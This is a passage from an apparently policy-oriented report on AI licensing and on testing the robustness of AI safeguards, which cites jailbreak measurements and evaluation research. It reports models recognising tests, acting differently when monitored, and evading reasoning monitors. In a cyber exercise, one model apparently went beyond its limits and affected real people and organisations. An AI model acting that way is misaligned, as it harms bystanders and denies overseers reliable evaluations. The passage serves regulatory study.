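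Some developers may blame their rivals for choices they would have made anyway. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. The leading developer also has a reason to want a common pace. If A and B in the first example both stopped at week 18, A's model would still be twice as capable as B's.

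Anthropic's delay is some evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote, but a company that wanted credit for caution without losing its lead would also choose a small delay. Support from companies that are behind is more convincing, because a common limit could keep them behind. OpenAI endorsed the employees' statement, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but none of them had to give up anything to do so. It would be better evidence if a developer that is behind supported a binding limit when lawmakers were about to vote on it.

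## Which AI rules already work like licence conditions?

Most safety measures that AI developers take are still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues reported that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models in 2025, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal duties. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills that year and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). But many of those laws cover matters such as faked election videos, and they don't assure a developer that its rivals will refuse the same requests or test their models for as long.

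British gambling licences suggest four tests of whether a rule could give that assurance:

- Permission: does a company need approval before it can sell?
- Coverage: does the duty bind every company that sells to the same customers?
- Outside checks: does someone other than the seller check that it complies?
- Withdrawal: can an authority take away the right to sell?

Applying a rule to every competitor does the most to remove the penalty for adding safeguards first, while outside checks and the threat of losing the right to sell stop rivals from quietly ignoring the rule. Requiring a licence before a company can sell matters less, since Ofcom can fine pornography sites that don't check ages although none of them needs a licence. But licensing does let a regulator know who is selling, and it requires sellers to show that they comply before they have any customers.

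A rule that passes all four tests can still leave part of the penalty in place if it doesn't specify how strict the safeguard must be, as with Britain's identity checks.

### China's pass marks for chatbots

China's rules come closest to a gambling licence. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any generative AI service that is open to the Chinese public and could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

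Under the rules this is a filing, but a company can't properly launch its service until the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, accepts the filing. It had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. Companies that build an app on a registered model go through a simpler process with local officials. The rules don't apply to research, or to systems that a company never offers to the public in China.

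China has set several pass marks for chatbots, whereas the Gambling Commission never set one for age checks. The pass marks come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard developed from that document, took effect on 1 November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a developer writes three sets of test questions, draws a random sample from each and counts the results.

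| What the test covers | Smallest question set | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

In a sample of 300 questions that it should refuse, a model must refuse at least 285. It may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 that it should answer. The second requirement limits safety friction, so a company can't pass by refusing everything that sounds political. The questions the model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

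Much of this is censorship. The standard lists 31 risks, and the first group concerns violations of "core socialist values". Other risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy. The standard has no separate pass mark for refusing to help with a biological weapon, the kind of risk that American developers' safety policies emphasise. Still, the Chinese rules show that a government can make a refusal rate a condition of launch for competing chatbots.

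Developers may run the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it, but officials then test the model too. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials put batches of questions to each model. An employee of one developer told the newspaper that the company's model failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months. So the developer lost time as well as flexibility, though its domestic rivals had to go through the same process.

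If a company refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked. A Chinese user who dislikes a chatbot's refusals will therefore find similar ones at every other registered service. The user could avoid them by using a VPN or running an open-weight model on their own computer, but few people are likely to bother for everyday questions.

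### The European Union's duties without a licence

The European Union's *AI Act* doesn't make developers wait for approval. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will.

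The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply wherever the developer is based, if it places the model on the European market, and they apply to open-weight models too. Coverage is therefore good on paper, except that developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line.

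A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show the European Commission that it has another adequate way to comply. The code therefore works rather like the Gambling Commission's ordinary code provisions, which let an operator depart from good practice if it can justify its own approach.

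Under the code, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk, normally by the time it releases the model. It should also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process. But the developer decides, within broad limits, how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could both comply even if one blocked twice as many biology questions as the other, and the code wouldn't protect the stricter company from losing biologists to its competitor.

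The Act is stronger on withdrawal. The Commission can tell a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20bn, the maximum would be €600m, far more than the £17m Entain paid. The power to remove a product can threaten a company almost as much as the power to revoke its licence, but the Commission has had this power for only four months.

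European rules can also cause sellers, rather than customers, to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld from the European Union a model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Some gambling companies similarly chose not to apply for a French licence. A strict company gains if it stays and a lax competitor leaves, but the rule doesn't protect its market share if it leaves first.

### California and New York

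California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and that earn more than $500m a year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

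The law doesn't require approval or an outside audit, though a developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m for each violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties. The attorney general can't use the law to take a model off the market.

SB 53 also holds companies to their own promises, which could put a company that adds safeguards first at a greater disadvantage. Suppose developer A's framework promises six weeks of outside testing before each release, while B's promises two. If both test for two weeks, only A has broken the law. A's promise works like an individual condition on a gambling licence, except that A wrote it itself. A can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. But a cautious lawyer might advise A to promise only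 two weeks from the start.

SB 53 does create a common rule for one safeguard, publication. If only one developer described how its models might cause a catastrophe, it could frighten customers and investors. Now every large developer has to publish something similar, so a frank report should stand out less. The rule doesn't help a developer whose customers object to a filter or a delay.

New York's *RAISE Act* is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. As in California, a developer won't need the state's approval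 to release a model.

Both laws exempt smaller companies, which spares start-ups the paperwork but also lets customers switch to developers the laws don't cover. A Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models may earn too little to fall under the main duties, and even if those duties applied, a state official would struggle to enforce them in China.

The state laws may not last. The White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. This was still a proposal in July 2026. Courts could also block some of the state laws. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal judges have blocked laws in California and Hawaii on election deepfakes because the laws could suppress legitimate speech such as parody. A company that sells chatbots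 could try the same argument against a rule on what they may tell users, though it would probably have a harder time using it against a duty to report incidents.

### Companion chatbots and known minors

Another Californian law, SB 243, also took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companion chatbots such as Character.AI's. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct.

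SB 243 specifies safeguards that customers notice, and it applies to small operators as well as large ones. A teenager in California should in principle meet the same interruptions on every companion site. Nobody inspects the sites in advance, and operators have no licence that the state could revoke. Instead, people harmed by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, and a court can order the operator to change its product.

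The law's weak point is that the extra protections apply only to users a site knows are minors. Suppose two companion sites each have 1,000 teenage users. Site A checks ages, identifies 900 of the teenagers, and has to interrupt and restrict them. Site B asks everyone to tick a box, and all 1,000 claim to be adults, so B may owe the extra protections to almost nobody. Because the law doesn't require age checks, A is still at a disadvantage for checking first, and the compulsory protections now add to that disadvantage.

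California may partly close this gap in 2027. Its *Digital Age Assurance Act*, due to take effect on 1 January, requires operating system companies to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device, and to pass an age range to apps on request. An app developer that receives the range counts as knowing the user's age. The check would then cost site A no more than site B. But whoever sets up the device just enters an age, so the check is closer to a tick box than to a gambling operator's search of official records. In addition, many companion services are websites rather than apps.

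### The White House Accord

The US government has relied on voluntary promises. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports. An executive order on 2 June led to a wider voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, but the administration kept the framework confidential.

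The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for the framework to be made public on grounds of transparency. Keeping the framework secret also weakens it as a common rule, because a developer that can't see the terms can't tell whether its rivals face the same review.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. President Trump called it "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord mentions possible future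 "laws or regulations" but doesn't propose any.

The Accord had no deadlines until early December, when the White House published some it had agreed with the six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

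The Accord fails the permission and withdrawal tests. Its coverage is also incomplete, because Microsoft and Amazon sell AI models but aren't among the six companies. The six do include most of the leading American developers, so if each one kept its promises, a customer trying to avoid them would have fewer places to go. But the promises mostly concern teams, auditors and meetings rather than the filters and refusals that customers notice, so the companies could still set very different standards for those.

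The Accord's requirement for an auditor, which looks like its strongest resemblance to gambling regulation, doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, pointed this out in Fortune (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). One developer could hire a firm that helped to design its controls and agree on a narrow scope, while another invited a searching review, and both would have kept their promise. Schellman sells this kind of assessment and would gain from tighter rules on who can provide it, but the Accord's text supports her objection.

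A promise to the president could still have some force. The companies want government contracts and good relations with Washington, and breaking a dated, public promise would embarrass them. US consumer protection law also forbids companies from deceiving customers, so a developer that advertised an outside audit and never had one might face legal action. Neither pressure would have much effect on a company that never signed.

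### Proposals that come closer to a licence

Amodei's November outline goes much further than the Accord. The fullest summary is *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A developer would assess risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model for risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The government could block a release if the risk was unacceptable. It could also block training and internal use, subject to a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

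This would pass the withdrawal test and nearly pass the permission test, since a developer couldn't count on releasing a model until the testers had finished. It would also fix the problem Desai found in the Accord, because the government would decide who was fit to test. The power over internal training has no equivalent in gambling, and it would cover competition in research as well as competition for customers.

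Amodei's case for compulsion is essentially the one Schelling made about hockey helmets. Stanton reports Amodei's warning that a single company acting unsafely could endanger the public, even if the others behaved safely. Amodei also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, though he gives no figures. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a similar idea on the same day. They want developers to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold, which would amount to a series of permissions.

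Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that the duties create fixed costs, which a large developer with one family of models can absorb. He wrote that the duties wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses are now adopting. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) contrasts this with safety advocates' view that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download and alter them.

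Both sides have a point, and much depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. Amodei's outline concerns frontier models, so a threshold like California's would exempt a business that adapts a small model for its own staff. But every exemption for small companies reduces coverage. If a strict filter drives a customer away from Anthropic, Anthropic loses that customer whether they go to OpenAI or to an exempt start-up.

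In September Sacks had raised a different objection, asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. They don't legally need it, as Anthropic showed when it delayed its own training run. The companies answer that slowing down alone is costly and achieves little. That may be true, but the argument would be more persuasive if they published what their voluntary safeguards had cost them.

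The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make federal evaluation a condition of release for AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and a developer that released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1m a day. This is not a full licence, because developers would have to cooperate with the tests but not pass them. The department would also have to draw up plans for permanent oversight, which could include licensing.

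The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is a prohibition rather than a licence. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Companies could not earn permission for the forbidden systems by adding safeguards, whereas a licence lets a company sell once it meets the conditions.

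Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it acts first. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Trump would veto any regulation they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats.

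### Which rules could remove the penalty?

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Permission before sale | Coverage | Outside checks | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Yes | Services open to the Chinese public | Yes, by officials | Yes |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | No, only notification | Large models on the EU market | Partly | Yes |
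| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Mainly the largest developers | Not required | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | Mainly the largest developers | Not required | No |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | No | Companion chatbots, but some duties only for known minors | No, though users can sue | No, though a court can order changes |
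| White House Accord | Voluntary, first deadlines on 31 December | No | Six companies | Yes, with no rules on who may audit | No |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | In effect, after testing | Frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Participation in testing, not approval | Large models | Yes, by the Department of Energy | Release without testing would be illegal |

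China's rules are the only ones in force that could remove most of the first-mover penalty for refusals, because they set a minimum refusal rate for every public chatbot and keep out services that miss it. The European rules could remove part of the penalty for careful testing, which every large developer now has to pay for, but not the penalty for strict filters. The American state laws could remove part of the penalty for publishing risks and reporting incidents. SB 243 could do the same for break reminders, among operators that know which of their users are minors.

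None of these governments has published evidence that its rule removed a penalty. Such evidence would be hard to find in China. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect, and several competitors launched theirs at the same time. There was hardly any period in which one company applied the official refusals to a mass market while its rivals didn't. The rule may have prevented a penalty, but nobody can compare market shares before and after.

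Companion chatbots are a better comparison. Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chats on 25 November 2025, five weeks before California's SB 243 took effect. If the law had removed teenagers' reason to switch to smaller companion sites, those sites should have become as strict as Character.AI. But many that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism examined in 2026 still relied on a tick box to check age. This doesn't prove that SB 243 failed, because Character.AI's ban went well beyond the law and some of those sites may have had few users in California. It is consistent with the law's weakness, which is that it requires little of a company that doesn't find out how old its users are. A researcher could test this by comparing how many new teenage users the stricter and laxer sites gained in California and in a state without such a law, before and after January 2026.

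## Could a regulator test whether an AI safeguard is robust?

A regulator can test an age check against a known fact, because official records usually contain a customer's date of birth. If a tester sends a 16-year-old to register, the site should refuse. An AI safeguard has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the two can use the same words. For example, a toxicologist and a poisoner might both ask how much of a drug is fatal. Somebody therefore has to decide which requests the model should refuse before a regulator can count the safeguard's mistakes.

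The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, suggests that developers may find it easier to block a kind of misuse when few legitimate requests resemble it. In computer security many do, because a company looking for weaknesses in its own network asks much the same questions as an attacker.

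Someone who gets past an AI filter can also publish the method, and thousands of strangers can use it that day. By contrast, a child who uses a parent's details to get past a gambling site's age check opens only one account, and the next child needs a different adult's details.

Developers also replace their models every few months and adjust the filters in between. They may sell one model with several sets of safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. For that reason, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report on each major version they offer customers rather than once per model.

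### What 300 failed attempts would prove

If a regulator makes 300 attempts to get forbidden help from a model and all of them fail, the safeguard could still let some attempts through. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is therefore about 1%. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit.

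If a safeguard withstands all 300 hostile attempts in a test, the regulator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. That could still mean nearly 10,000 successes in a million attempts. The real number might be zero, but 300 attempts can't show that. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million attempts with no successes. Software can send millions of prompts, but a person or another program also has to judge the answers.

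Even the 1% limit holds only if attackers choose their methods as the tester did. Suppose there are 10,000 possible methods and only one works. A tester who tries 300 of them at random has a 97% chance of missing it. If an attacker then finds it and posts it online, the success rate among people who copy it rises from 0.01% to nearly 100%, even though the safeguard hasn't changed.

A regulator can also tolerate more failures in an age check than in an AI safeguard. Between 2% and 5% of gambling sites failed the Gambling Commission's online tests in 2009, which counted as a good result. When an operator discovers a child's account, it can close the account and return the deposits, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once an AI has given them. If one in 10,000 successful requests came from someone able and willing to act on the answer, the 10,000 successes above would include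 one such person, and even one might be too many.

Most successful attempts to bypass a safeguard would matter much less than the most serious ones. AISI points out that a model's compliance with a harmful request doesn't show whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. A sensible pass mark would therefore depend on the subject, and would allow far fewer successful attempts to get help with a biological weapon than to get a rude joke.

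### How strong are the leading safeguards?

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of forbidden requests. When it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found one for every system it had tested, but doing so had become much harder for some systems. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find one for a leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

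AISI didn't name the two systems, so part of the difference between them may be due to their developers rather than their dates. It also found that some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available methods, while others took specialists many hours. The same model could be well defended in biology but poorly defended in other areas.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measured the strength of safeguards by estimating how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal method of attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes running the same automated attacks on four leading models in fields including chemical, biological and cyber misuse. FAR.AI counted a method as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

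| Tester | System and field | What it took to defeat the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Leading system, biology | 10 minutes of expert time |
| AISI | Leading system released six months later, biology | More than 7 hours |
| AISI | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, computer security | 6 hours |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5, every field tested | $58 |
| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | No method found, estimated cost above $14,000 |

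OpenAI (2026) released GPT-5.5 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". This may well be true, because the claim compares them with the safeguards on OpenAI's own earlier models. A customer or regulator would learn more from the six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder.

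FAR.AI's costs assume a low-effort attacker who uses its software. For some models, an expert who learned from each result could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 is also an estimate from a search that found nothing, so it doesn't mean anyone could buy a working method at that price.

These results bear on the first-mover penalty because better models did not automatically have strong safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, UK AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to developers' effort. FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment. A developer that has made that investment competes with others that, on this evidence, have invested much less.

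### Models that recognise tests

A regulator might also want to test a model's own conduct, such as whether it breaks rules or deceives its operator during a long task. But the model may detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

In UK AISI's December figures, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

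An invented example shows how badly this could mislead a tester. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real, but in only 1% of those it classifies as possible tests. If it classifies 96% of the tester's tasks as possible tests, the tester will find that it breaks the rules in about 1.4% of them. If it classifies all of its customers' tasks as real, it will break the rules in 10% of those. More tests of the same kind would only make the 1.4% estimate more precise.

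A model may consider that a task could be a test without acting differently, however. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits, in which an AI judge looked for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found them in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a regulator wouldn't know whether to adjust the score up or down.

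A model's belief that it is being tested can make its conduct worse as well as better. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation, so believing it was in a test may have made its conduct worse.

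The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. A regulator that followed this advice could fail a model for what it did in a test, but good behaviour would count for much less. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in such exercises because they were better trained or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

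This matters much less for an external filter, which usually scores the text of one exchange at a time. The filter has no task of its own to complete, and it should give the same text much the same score whether the user is a regulator or a criminal. Refusals fall somewhere in between, because the model produces them itself and could refuse more readily when a prompt looks like a test.

The developer could still recognise the regulator's account and apply a stricter filter to it. A regulator can prevent this by posing as an ordinary customer when it buys access, as test purchasers do in betting shops. The regulator would need legal permission, since developers' terms generally forbid attempts to get harmful answers. The developer might also mistake the tester for an attacker and close the account.

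Filters that monitor a model's own behaviour are harder to test than those that monitor customers. They often read the reasoning the model writes down as it works, so they depend on the model writing down what matters. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

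### Alternatives to one pass mark

A regulator could set a minimum effort needed to break a safeguard instead of a maximum failure rate. For example, a team with specified skills and budget might have to fail to find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours. This fits the way AISI already works, and the regulator could raise the number of hours as models become more dangerous. GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" along these lines, which would show whether a product's safeguards are adequate against different kinds of attacker. A company could then need a higher level to sell a model that can design viruses than to sell a homework helper.

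However, the hours measure only how long the first discovery takes. Once someone has published the method, the next attacker needs minutes. A licence would therefore also have to set a deadline for the developer to repair a known flaw. Results would also depend on the testers' skill, and a developer would have an incentive to choose a mediocre team.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards takes a simpler approach, listing attacks that a leading model should withstand, all of which other developers already defend against. Like the Gambling Commission's demand for "all reasonable improvements" to age checks, the standard could make rivals catch up sooner with the first developer to add a defence. But it is only a minimum, and FAR.AI says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure. FAR.AI also keeps some of its attacks unpublished. A regulator would have to do the same, since developers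 could otherwise train their filters on the attacks used in the test.

Any such standard also needs a limit on wrongly blocked requests, like the one in China's rules. GovAI wants developers to report how often they block harmless prompts in a shared benchmark, and Scale Labs' *Fortress* already measures the trade-off between preventing harmful answers and losing useful ones. The choice of questions matters because blocking can be concentrated in one field. Anthropic's first filter rarely blocked ordinary requests but often blocked advanced chemistry questions, so a limit on the average rate would not have helped chemists.

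Methods for measuring the robustness of AI safeguards are still immature. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, does not identify the best combination of safeguards because measuring their resilience was still "an active research area". *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has since introduced a benchmark for how much less safe a model becomes under attack, but it is only version 0.5. A regulator that included this version in a licence might have to revise the licence within a year.

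A regulator that starts with a limited release doesn't have to settle everything in advance. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that is more optimistic than the public about the harm its product may do. Taxing the harm afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer that expects little harm also expects to pay little tax. They propose that the regulator either approve the product or order a trial and set its size. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow full release or withdraw the product.

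In the model, a bigger trial is more likely to reveal the harm. If 10,000 users are enough to reveal it for certain and the chance rises in proportion to the number of users, a trial with 2,500 users has a 25% chance of revealing it. This works for harms that many users experience, such as bad medical advice, but dangerous users are too rare. If one user in 100,000 wants to build a weapon, a trial with 10,000 ordinary customers has about a 10% chance of including one, and a trial with vetted customers should include almost none. Guerreiro and colleagues count expert attacks as part of the trial, and nearly all the evidence about this kind of misuse would have to come from those attacks. The model also assumes that the developer can withdraw the product and has no competitors, so it can't be used to estimate how much a company with rivals would lose by waiting.

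Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester thought of, but only if people submit them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes several obstacles for outside researchers who find a flaw. Each developer has its own reporting channel, confidentiality agreements keep findings from the public, and the developer rates the flaw's severity despite having an interest in a low rating. Some researchers may not report at all, because probing a model can break its terms of use. As with reports of children gambling, a low count could therefore mean few failures or few reports. A single official channel with legal protection for researchers would make the count more useful.

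Finally, a regulator could ask the developer for a reasoned case and look for holes in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an idea of such a case. Its argument about misaligned conduct is built from numbered claims, such as that severe, pervasive misbehaviour that has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". It then lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This approach can draw on every kind of evidence and doesn't require precision that nobody has. But "very unlikely" is hard to enforce, because one developer might mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. The more careful of the two would again bear the higher cost.

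The most practical rule for removing the first-mover penalty would probably require filters to withstand a set of known attacks, take a minimum amount of effort to break on the most dangerous subjects, and stay under a cap on wrongly blocked requests in each field. The same requirements would apply to every developer, and a regulator could repeat the tests after each significant update. Passing the tests wouldn't prove that a safeguard will hold. Claims about a model's own conduct would have to rest on argument and inspection for now.

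### Who could do the testing?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the obvious candidate to run such tests in Britain. It had studied more than 30 systems by late 2025, and it doesn't depend on developers for its budget, though it does depend on them for access. In September, Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without giving it to AISI first. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. A licence condition could make such tests compulsory, but the tester would need enough capacity to keep up with the releases.

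Public testers can also have accidents, and an AI cyber test can put bystanders at risk in a way that a test purchase in a betting shop does not. After the Mythos 5 incident, the UK's AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and resumed most of its work, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5.1 came out during the pause, though that doesn't show it came out then because of the pause. If the law had required a cyber test before release, every developer might have had to wait for AISI to fix its test environment.

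Private testers are short of capacity as well. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some said they were getting far less time with models before release while computing costs rose. They also learn less from each test if they see only the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It has taken steps towards doing this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal, but its point about timing still holds.

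Relying on a developer for access can threaten an auditor's independence even when the auditor is unpaid. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 before release without payment. It used Anthropic's interface and some information Anthropic supplied, then drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, and nothing suggests that Anthropic changed METR's conclusions. Still, an evaluator that needs the company's permission to examine the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with it. That reason is stronger when the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the White House Accord allows.

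*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay private regulators that compete to oversee AI companies. In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each violation they catch discourages thorough oversight. Suppose thorough oversight costs £1m more per developer than superficial oversight. Developers can see when a regulator is thorough, so they follow the rules, and the regulator catches nobody and loses the extra £1m. It then switches to superficial oversight to save money, and the developers become less careful.

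Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss a violation they should have caught. If the fee is £2m and thorough checks cost an extra £1m, a thorough regulator keeps £1m, while a superficial one keeps £2m if nobody notices what it missed. When developers cut corners under superficial oversight, a thorough regulator earns more on average only if the government discovers missed violations more than half the time.

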